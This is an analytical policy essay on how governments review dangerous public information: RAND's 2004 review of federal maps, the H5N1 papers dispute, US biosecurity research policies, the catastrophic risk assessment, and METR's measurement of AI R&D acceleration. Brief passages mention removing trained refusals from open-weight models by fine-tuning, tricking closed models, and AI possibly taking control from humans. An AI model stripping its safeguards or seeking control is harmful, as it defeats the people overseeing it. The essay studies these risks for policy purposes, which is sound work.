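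RAND's review was also limited because agencies had already withdrawn some data. RAND identified 39 datasets that agencies had removed or put behind passwords since the attacks, including all four that failed both tests. It could not open two of those four, so it must have ranked them without seeing their current contents.

Writing for an open-government group, Moulton (2004) argued in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* that the study showed the removals had been unnecessary. This is true of most of them. But if RAND's rankings are correct, the hurried removals also included every dataset in the sample that was both useful and hard to replace. The agencies restricted about ten datasets for each one that deserved closer attention. Whether restricting that many was reasonable cannot be determined from the study, because that depends on the third test.

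RAND hardly applied the third test. It listed benefits of public access, including safer navigation, better emergency planning and cheaper government, but found almost no research that put a value on them. In one example, a Texas rancher disputed his tax bill on the grounds that his land had no water, then dropped the complaint when an official showed him an aerial photograph of it beside the Guadalupe River. The photograph was clearly useful, but it is much harder to add up thousands of such uses and compare the total with a small reduction in the risk of an attack.

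The sponsors also had an interest in the outcome. The US Geological Survey, the civilian mapping agency, was a partner in the study. The two agencies assembled a team that reviewed the research, and the study recommended that both help others identify sensitive information. Their interests partly differed, since one is an intelligence agency and the other exists largely to publish maps, and this may have given some protection against bias.

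### From three tests to a decision procedure

RAND had warned that agencies were making inconsistent decisions, so one agency could undo another's restriction by publishing the same information. In 2005 the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across the federal government, turned the three tests into a 14-step procedure in its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data*. The procedure set out the order in which to ask the questions and when to stop, but gave agencies no new powers.

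Suppose a state environmental agency keeps a map of hazardous chemicals stored at industrial sites. The map shows the quantity of each chemical, updated daily, and the names and phone numbers of security staff.

The agency first checks that the data are its own. If another organisation had produced them, the agency would have to follow that organisation's instructions. The agency then starts a written record of its reasons so that it can explain or reconsider the decision later.

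The next question is whether the data would help someone choose a target or plan an attack. The guidelines do not treat the existence or general layout of a plant as sensitive. A yearly average of the chemicals on site is less concerning than a daily inventory, so this map needs a closer look.

Officials then check whether the same information is available elsewhere, in old maps, directories, libraries and technical publications, or visible from the road. If it is, they leave the data public, because hiding their own copy would achieve little. In this case they find the addresses but not the daily quantities or staff details.

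The next step is to weigh the security risks of releasing the data against the public benefits. The Federal Geographic Data Committee gives the example of two plants, one storing 50,000 pounds of a chemical and the other 20 pounds. The difference could help an attacker choose between them, but it also matters to someone deciding whether to live next door. The committee advises agencies to consult both the people who use the data and security experts, but warns that the experts may overestimate the risk and are unlikely to know how much is available from other sources.

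If the agency decides that the risk is greater, it should first try to change the data. It could summarize the quantities and delete the staff details, provided that no disclosure law requires the exact figures. It must then repeat the tests on the new version. If no change would make the data safe enough, it can limit access, for example to fire services and police, but this also requires legal authority. An agency that cannot get that authority has to leave the data public even though it has concluded that they are dangerous.

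RAND analyzed the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, an annual record of toxic substances that industrial sites release or manage as waste. Federal law requires its publication. RAND's targeting specialists thought the data were too old and too general to be of much use to an attacker. The researchers found the same facts about one Pennsylvania oil refinery in the inventory by checking state databases, a telephone directory and a mapping website. They ranked the inventory's overall significance as very low and saw no security benefit in restricting it.

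### Comparing the three reviews

| Reviewed material | What reviewers assessed | What remained unknown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb manuals | How easy they were to find, and how often suspects had them | Whether they led to more bombings or more effective bombs | A crime that depends on intent or knowledge |
| Chemical accident scenarios | The added risk of crime and the safety benefits of disclosure | How to compare the two | Reading rooms |
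| Maps and location data | Usefulness to attackers and availability elsewhere | The value of public access, and the risk from combined data | A decision procedure for agencies |

The reviewers disagreed about whether it is worth making information harder to get when a determined person can still obtain it. Under the mapping guidelines, an agency stops considering restrictions once it finds the same information in an open source. The reading-room rule is based on the idea that delay and the loss of anonymity may deter some attackers, or at least make it harder to compare targets. Which view is right depends on the attacker, since a well-organised group would send people to the reading rooms, while an impulsive individual might give up. None of the reviews tested this, although officials could have timed volunteers as they assembled a list of targets under the new reading-room rules.

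The disagreement matters more as search tools improve. Someone who can quickly find and combine scattered facts has more alternatives to any one government dataset, so more datasets will fail the uniqueness test and stay public, even as the danger from the combined facts may be rising. The test is a sensible way to judge whether restricting one dataset would work, but a poor indicator of how dangerous public information has become. The First Amendment analysis of the bomb manuals has the same limitation, because it also gives great weight to whether the facts are available elsewhere.

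None of the three reviews became a regular exercise. Section 709 required one study of bomb manuals, and the 1999 law required one set of assessments before the chemical rule. RAND recommended that the government develop a more complete method for protecting sensitive sites, but did not propose repeating its survey at fixed intervals. The Federal Geographic Data Committee promised to review its guidelines within five years, considering changes in security risks and whether the guidelines had worked. The committee's list of current publications, *FGDC Guidelines*, gives the June 2005 version. Even an on-time review would have covered only the procedure, because the committee set no deadline for agencies to recheck the datasets they had cleared.

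RAND's survey would be the easiest of the three to repeat. A new team could draw a sample the same way, ask mapping and targeting specialists to rank it separately, and compare the shares with those from 2004. The team would also need to test combinations of datasets and use the search tools an attacker would now have.

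## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Officials reviewed the bomb manuals and federal maps after they were already public. In late 2011, the US government had a chance to act before two scientific papers about a dangerous influenza virus were published, while their details were still private. An expert advisory board recommended withholding the details, then reversed its position about three months later.

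### How the papers reached the board

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It rarely passed from one person to another, and scientists were unsure whether it could ever adapt to spread among mammals. Two research teams with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed that it could by producing viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as substitutes for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

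Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The journals, their peer reviewers and US officials recognised that someone might misuse the results, so the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The National Research Council's committee had suggested this federal board in 2004 for reviews of genome science. The NSABB's members are outside experts, and its advice is not binding.

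The main finding was already public. According to Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute, *New Scientist* reported on Fouchier's work in September 2011, before the board began its review. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard already existed, because readers knew that such a virus was possible. The board could still try to contain the data hazard from the methods and the specific genetic changes.

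On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's advice that the authors should publish their general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors. It also promised to set up a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing details.

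Board members explained their reasons the following month in a *Science* article, which also appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that the possible harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. But they described those who might misuse the details only as "some person, organization, or government," and did not estimate how much the details would add to what any of them could already do. They disagreed about this when they met again.

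### Why redaction failed

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in their most sensitive H5N1 work. The two journals also held back the papers. The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including scientists involved in the work and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read, under tight security, both the full papers and the versions with details removed.

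The participants concluded that redaction was not workable for these papers. Nobody had decided who could see the missing details, which organisation would choose those people, or how it could send the details securely to laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. The participants thought such a system might be useful in later cases, but that nobody could create one in time for this one. They preferred full publication because the genetic data could help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. But first they wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety.

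They also noted that the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could probably work out what the authors had removed. If so, redaction would mainly hinder less skilled people. The meeting's report does not estimate how many of them could have used the full papers.

WHO had another reason to worry about secrecy, because a country that supplied virus samples and then could not see the results would have had less incentive to supply more. The laboratories had received their samples through WHO's influenza network, and in 2011 WHO's member states had agreed on rules for sharing both viruses and the benefits of research on them. However, the meeting was not a neutral test of the security question, because WHO had asked for practical solutions and postponed the wider social debate, and some participants had a direct interest in the papers.

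Export law made selective sharing even harder. In a footnote to its March 2012 policy on dual-use research, the US government warned that restricting publication could have consequences under US export controls, which otherwise exempt fundamental research. Officials who removed details from a paper might therefore have had to get licences to send those details to the foreign laboratories that needed them.

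Dutch officials applied export law at an earlier stage, holding that Fouchier needed a licence to send his revised manuscript to a journal abroad. They granted him one in late April 2012. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, acknowledged that the Dutch government was conducting its own review under its own laws. An American board could recommend publishing Fouchier's paper but could not decide whether he was allowed to send it.

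The secure system was not ready in time. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reported that by May, those discussing the system had concluded that nobody could develop it quickly, if at all.

Imperiale and Relman, who had both taken part in the board's decision, published *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* in 2017. They wrote that the 1985 policy on fundamental research still left only two formal options, unrestricted release and classification, and they considered classification impractical for findings from open, international science. The 1982 report behind that policy had described a grey area between the two and suggested that scientists could voluntarily limit what they shared.

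### The second vote

The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. Both authors had revised their papers, and the members received unpublished data on the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. For Fouchier's, they voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

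NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supports open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the possible harm is so great that no benefit could justify it. Most members thought the revised papers met neither condition for withholding. In their view, the papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. They had also become more confident that the data would help with surveillance, and feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation.

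The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the science. They thought Fouchier's virus appeared as dangerous as the one he had started with, and that his paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted that the data would soon improve surveillance much, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain. However, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, Fouchier said his revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets.

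Since the two sides were reading the same manuscript, a vote could decide what to do but not who was right. A further technical assessment by people with no stake in the research might have reduced their disagreement. Like the 2004 judgement about genomes, the majority's view could become outdated, but the board set no date for reviewing the papers again. It recommended periodic review only for the government's oversight process.

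On 20 April Collins announced that he and the HHS secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later in the year.

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, who directed the University of Minnesota's Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy, was one of the dissenters. He had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. In a letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, he argued that officials had arranged the March meeting in a way "designed to produce the outcome that occurred." He thought they were more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in weighing the risks carefully, though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive.

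The letter leaked on 13 April. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes its contents in detail, though Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News. His most serious objection was that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect their work. He also said that nobody working in frontline surveillance had tested the claim that the data would help them, and that the security briefing was nearly useless because it ignored careless or rogue scientists. Another dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, said his letter raised valid points.

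Patterson replied on 25 April that NIH had not tried to steer the board towards any "right answer," according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). She said the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals. She wrote that she had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm, nor any record of his suggesting other speakers. Osterholm, however, said he had tried to get some senior influenza experts invited.

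On surveillance, Patterson pointed out that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and WHO had attended. She said that several agencies had given the security briefing and many members had found it thorough. As for the lack of disinterested experts, she replied that the board's members were experts whom the government had chosen for their impartiality, and that most of them had judged that the papers were not immediately useful to an attacker.

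Her reply answers the charge of a rigged agenda better than it answers the complaint about conflicts of interest. Even impartial board members depend on outside testimony about techniques they do not use themselves, and here that testimony came from people with a stake in the result. Outsiders cannot check either side's account of the briefing because it was classified. The arrangement also created a situation that the National Research Council's committee had worried about in 2004, since NIH had funded both studies and the board reported to the government through Patterson.

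The same board had unanimously opposed full publication in December, so NIH's involvement does not by itself explain the result. The papers, the supporting data and the speakers all changed between the two votes, so no one can tell how much each contributed to the reversal. NIH could have made this easier to judge by asking members to record their views after reading the revised papers and again after hearing the speakers.

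### Lists of agents and experiments

On 29 March 2012, the day the board convened, the government issued a policy intended to catch such problems before the research was finished. It told federal agencies to search the projects they funded for "dual use research of concern." A project had to meet three conditions to qualify:

- it involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus or the smallpox virus
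- it was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat
- officials could reasonably expect someone to misuse the results directly and cause a serious threat

If a project qualified, the agency would work with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk. If the plan was not enough, officials could classify the research, stop funding it or ask the researchers to withhold details.

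A list of agents is easy to apply, because two officials will usually agree on whether a virus is on it. But it leaves out whatever its writers did not anticipate. The 2012 list contained no coronavirus and omitted the mouse virus in the Australian study of 2001, although that study had raised fears about smallpox. Imperiale and Relman cite a theoretical study that modelled an attack on the food supply with botulinum toxin. The toxin was on the list, but the study involved no laboratory work, so it would have had none of the seven effects. They add that people who do such modelling often work outside the usual oversight and may not know its history.

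A second policy in 2014 made universities and other research institutions responsible for screening their work, but it covered the same agents and effects, so it had the same gaps.

### Anticipated effects

In October 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2016 the NSABB proposed criteria for such research, covering pathogens likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting rules with a similar test. The 2017 rules were based on what an experiment was likely to create, so work on an unlisted virus could now trigger a review.

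This test leaves out pathogens that spread easily but cause mild disease, and those that threaten only livestock or crops. Imperiale and Relman point out that the NSABB's criteria also covered only gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities.

A test based on expected results also depends on researchers' foresight. Imperiale and Relman thought that dangerous information might reach the publication stage because the results had surprised everyone, nobody had reviewed the project beforehand, or reviewers had decided that its benefits were worth the risk. The results of the Australian mouse study were a surprise. The researchers were trying to develop a vaccine, so asking what results they expected would probably not have stopped them. Prepublication review could have caught the problem, but the 2012 and 2017 rules concentrated on funding and research plans.

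According to Atanda and colleagues, the NSABB concluded in 2023 that the earlier policies had captured only a small fraction of the relevant work. The board also criticised the policies' limited transparency and asked for a wider scope. In May 2024 the government responded with a single policy that combined a longer list of agents with a separate test for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Research could now raise concern if someone could misuse its results with minor modifications, whereas the 2012 policy had required that the results could be misused directly.

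### From the 2025 order to the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function" work and called for a new policy. Officials suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

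The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and covers any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can cause harm. It keeps seven outcomes that closely resemble the effects in the 2012 policy. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of these outcomes if the project could also have serious consequences for society, which can include an information hazard.

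If a project only has the potential for such an outcome, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. A project has that potential if relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood." Results that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. The policy gives no figures for either phrase, although the difference between them can decide whether a project is reviewed or banned.

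| Rule | What triggers action | What the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | A listed agent, one of seven effects and a risk of direct misuse | Unlisted agents, most modelling and unexpected results |
| 2017 rules | Expected creation of a pathogen that spreads widely and causes severe disease in people | Threats only to animals or crops, and unexpected results |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents with specified effects, or expected pandemic potential | Dangerous work outside both groups |
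| 2025 order | Federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function | Privately funded research |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent, one of seven outcomes and possible serious consequences | Most purely computational research and much privately funded research |

A broader trigger covers more dangerous work but is harder to apply consistently. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter controls, told reporters that the new policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage all infectious disease research. Tuberculosis illustrates their concern because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objected that the policy's broad categories could block research needed for future outbreaks.

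When scientists apply for funding, the lead researcher must first decide whether the project falls under the policy and confirm the answer in writing. The lead researcher understands the work best but also has an interest in getting it funded. To discourage false or careless answers, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare to be outside the policy. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which may lead cautious scientists to avoid even permissible work.

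The policy would probably have prevented the 2012 dispute by stopping the experiments. Both teams deliberately changed how a virus spread, which is one of the outcomes the policy lists. But it offers much less guidance on handling dangerous results once they exist. It allows safeguards on sharing information as a condition of funding, and suggests that journals consider extra review of sensitive papers. It does not create the secure channel that the NSABB requested in 2012 for sharing details.

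The policy also largely excludes purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design new biological agents. It applies when they propose to make such an agent in the laboratory, or when the computational work involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern. For other computational work, the White House will convene agencies to monitor AI in biology. The gap has become more important since Imperiale and Relman warned about modelling in 2017. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, write that a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus. They also describe researchers' warning that developers often release biological AI models without basic safety assessments. A separate proposal would restrict some of the pathogen data used to train such models.

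As of early December 2026, the new system is still in transition. The deadline for creating the independent body passed on 18 October, and agencies' guidance to research institutions was due on 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists.

The White House must review the policy at least every four years and consider new risks from scientific and technological advances. These reviews are more frequent than a ten-year review, but they cover the rules for research and do not require anyone to reassess papers that are already public. The policy therefore does not schedule a review of the majority's 2012 judgement that the H5N1 papers were not immediately useful to an attacker.

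## The ten-year catastrophic risk assessment in US law

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to send four congressional committees a detailed assessment of catastrophic risk within a year and another every ten years after that. By comparison, the White House must review its biology policy every four years. The act does not mention dangerous information, but a government could review such information on the same ten-year timetable.

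### What the act requires

Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale," and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

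Every assessment must include:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
- analyses of the most worrying individual threats and the uncertainty about each
- a full list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
- an explanation of what limits the assessment and how research, money or new powers could help
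- proposals for assessing the risk on an ongoing basis

The secretary has to consult outside experts on each kind of threat and coordinate with the national security adviser, the directors of the FBI and the National Science Foundation, and senior officials from the departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, among others. The law's list omits the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence, who might know most about which groups would misuse a piece of information, but the secretary can add anyone.

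The act sets a schedule for assessment but no threshold or trigger for action. If the assessors found that some risk had doubled, they would have to report it, but nobody would have to act on it. Even the legislation that the secretary may recommend is supposed to support further assessment. The act's other main requirements are a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe and an exercise to test that strategy.

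### How RAND carried out the first assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified and nonsensitive literature on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The assessment came out ten months after the act's deadline, around the end of October 2024 according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024).

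The researchers assessed four kinds of consequences: deaths, ecosystem damage, societal instability, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They estimated likelihood where they thought the evidence allowed it.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change in risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Constant |
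| Asteroid or comet | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Constant or falling |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
| Pandemic | Less than 0.02% a year for influenza as deadly as in 1918 | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount |

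The estimates differ greatly in quality. The volcano figure is based on a geological record and implies a chance of about 0.2% over the act's 30-year horizon. The range for nuclear war is so wide that any total for all six hazards would depend mostly on which nuclear war estimate the researchers chose. The act calls for such a total, but Willis and colleagues left it out of the list of tasks they drew from the act. They explained that evidence about several of the hazards is too sparse for reliable probabilities, and that ranking such different processes by a single number would hide more information than it gave. For every hazard, they instead asked how it could cause a catastrophe, how bad that would be, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was.

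This is a reasonable way to explain unfamiliar risks to officials, but it gives the next team little to measure against. In 2033 that team can check whether astronomers have revised the asteroid figures, but if it finds that the pandemic risk is "increasing" again, it will not know whether the risk is increasing faster than in 2024.

### How the assessment treated AI

Willis and colleagues call a risk deeply uncertain when analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the important causes interact, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. They put AI in this category. They cite a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, but they treat this result as a record of opinion within the field.

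The assessment's conclusions about AI are less tentative than the label suggests. It found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humans in the next 30 years, and too little evidence that AI's effects on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe in that time. It warns elsewhere that low confidence in an outcome does not mean a low probability, but an official who reads only the conclusions could easily take the lack of evidence to mean that the risk is low. The ten-year forecast is also inconsistent, since a table lists the risk from AI as increasing while the text says the uncertainty makes any change hard to determine.

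These judgements depended heavily on how fast AI would improve. In 2024 the researchers could only report that experts disagreed. Some expected a lack of data and computing power to slow progress, while others thought AI might begin to improve itself. More evidence on that question became available within two years.

### What a chapter on technical information would add

The assessment has no chapter on the spread of technical information, but its chapters on pandemics and AI discuss it. Willis and colleagues thought that the knowledge and equipment needed for a biological weapon had become much more widely available. They wrote that intent might now be the most important limitation for states and some skilled individuals. They also stressed that an attacker would need practical skill, testing and physical tools, and that turning a digital design into a working weapon is difficult, so these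 practical demands may still be the main obstacle for other attackers.

They also described something close to marginal uplift: information from an AI model helps a malicious person only to the extent that the person could not get it elsewhere and was held back mainly by a lack of information. As evidence of AI's limits, they cited a 2023 study by their RAND colleagues Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in which a language model's advice on biological weapons contained basic misunderstandings. That finding applies to the models of 2023, and the next assessment is not due until December 2033.

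The researchers gave AI its own chapter even though they said it has no physical effect of its own and mainly amplifies other risks. The assessment could treat information the same way, despite the objection that information isn't a hazard in the way that a volcano is. The act lets the secretary add other matters to the assessment, so a chapter on information would not need a new law.

A review of dangerous public information would need new evidence, because a search of published papers cannot establish how much a novice gains from public sources. The researchers would have to commission trials that compare people working with and without AI models, and record the results so that a later team could reproduce them. They would also have to weigh the costs and likely effect of a restriction. RAND's use of nonsensitive literature suits supervolcanoes but would be awkward for this subject. A published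 chapter could describe trends for broad classes of information, but could not name the most dangerous items.

The act's definitions would also exclude much dangerous information, such as bomb manuals and chemical plant data, which could help someone kill many people without setting back civilisation. A chapter limited to global catastrophes would cover pandemic pathogens and perhaps some attacks on critical infrastructure, and another review would have to cover the rest.

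### The case for a decade

Some of the hazards barely change in ten years, so an annual estimate of the chance of a supereruption would repeat the same number. A longer gap also makes it easier to distinguish a trend from a bad year. A full assessment takes a lot of work, and the first one missed its deadline even though the researchers mostly summarised other people's findings.

Setting a fixed and distant date also helps keep reviewers from reacting to recent events. Senator Feinstein's proposed ban on bomb instructions and the hurried removal of government maps were both reactions to recent terrorist attacks. Pielke, a policy scholar, values the assessment partly because it can direct attention to risks that the public is not discussing. He notes that most scientists and policymakers had paid little attention to pandemics for a long time before COVID-19.

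For information hazards, a fixed schedule also avoids alerting adversaries. A government that suddenly opens a review of some class of public information tells them that it has found something worrying, but starting a review that was due that year anyway reveals nothing.

The last argument for a long cycle is that it encourages stable methods, so each assessment can be compared with the one before. This argument is weaker for AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly notes that few tests cover a wide enough range of models to show a long trend. A test that suits the models of one assessment may be far too easy by the next, so reviewers would have to replace their tests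 between assessments and run the old and new ones side by side.

### How fast AI is changing

The best evidence on the pace of AI comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

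Researchers estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when the researchers included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to the tests.

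METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster.

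If the rate of 1.9 continued, the ten years between two assessments would contain 19 years of progress at the earlier pace, compared with 14 years at a rate of 1.4 and 11 at 1.1. Ten years would be too long to wait even at the lowest rate, or if METR's estimate proved too high, because the earlier pace was already fast. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a month before the act became law, and Epoch AI found that several measures of capability sped up around 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length.

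However, the estimate does not measure how dangerous public information has become. A model can get much better at programming without being much more help to a novice in a laboratory. METR's figure also includes unreleased models, which most attackers cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. For a reviewer of public information, unreleased models are mainly a warning of what the public may be able to use later.

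Judgements about AI can also go out of date within months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had probably crossed it. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from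 future models, it had crossed the threshold.

### Five-year and annual reviews

Other reviews run on shorter cycles. Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to check at least every five years whether their classification guides still fit current circumstances, and the Department of Energy follows the same interval for nuclear secrets. This is manageable because each guide is a finite document and an agency is responsible for it. Public information has no such list and no owner, so reviewers would first have to decide what to look at. Five years is also too long for AI. A review finished in December 2021 could not have covered ChatGPT, and the next one would not be due until December 2026.

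Annual assessments of AI come closer to keeping up with the technology. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries, first appeared in January 2025. Its writers added shorter updates later that year because they thought the field was moving too fast for one annual publication. But a yearly survey of AI covers only part of the hazard. To judge whether an old paper on a virus has become more dangerous, reviewers also need to know about laboratory equipment, DNA suppliers and new medicines.

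### A fixed review with updates

A government could keep the ten-year review and add two faster processes to it.

| Process | Timing | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every ten years | Reconsider which information and adversaries to cover, which methods to use, and what open access is worth |
| Update | Every year or two | Repeat a fixed set of measurements and recheck the judgements most likely to expire |
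| Early review | After an event agreed in advance | Answer one question about one class of information by a deadline |

The full review would have to mark the judgements that depend on current technology. If RAND had done so in 2024, the finding that a language model misunderstood biological weapons would have been near the top of the list. An update in 2025 could have repeated the test with newer models and left the chapter on supervolcanoes unchanged.

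Updates of this kind need not take much work. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly six months of one person's time. But METR's researchers depended on Anthropic's cooperation and had to accept the company's redactions. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the full version. An official reviewer would need a legal right to see the data.

An early review would often follow an alarming event, when officials are under pressure to restrict too much, and its existence could alert adversaries. Reviewing on a fixed date avoids both problems. A government could reduce the first problem by making any emergency restriction lapse at the next scheduled update unless reviewers renewed it. It could reduce the second by keeping the early review confidential and publishing its conclusions in the next scheduled update if that was safe.

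The act already requires each assessment to propose ways to judge the risk on an ongoing basis. Willis and colleagues likewise called for continual monitoring and for plans that adjust to new information. But the act schedules nothing between one ten-year assessment and the next. The secretary could start issuing updates voluntarily, but a successor could stop them unless Congress amended the act to require them.

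## The US plan to monitor open AI models and act at a threshold

In July 2024, a few months before RAND's assessment came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report proposed continuously monitoring one class of public information, the weights of open AI models, and considering restrictions when an indicator crossed a threshold. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and they determine how it responds. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and let users send in requests.

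### Why released weights behave like public information

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer take the model back or see what people do with it. NTIA's *Background* chapter cites Mistral, a French company that released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models have "no undo button."

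Users can also change an open model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model (briefly training it on new examples) and then share the altered version. People trick closed models into answering too, but the developer can ban those users and fix the weakness for everyone at once.

A government can also get a closed model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The same order would do little to restrict an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

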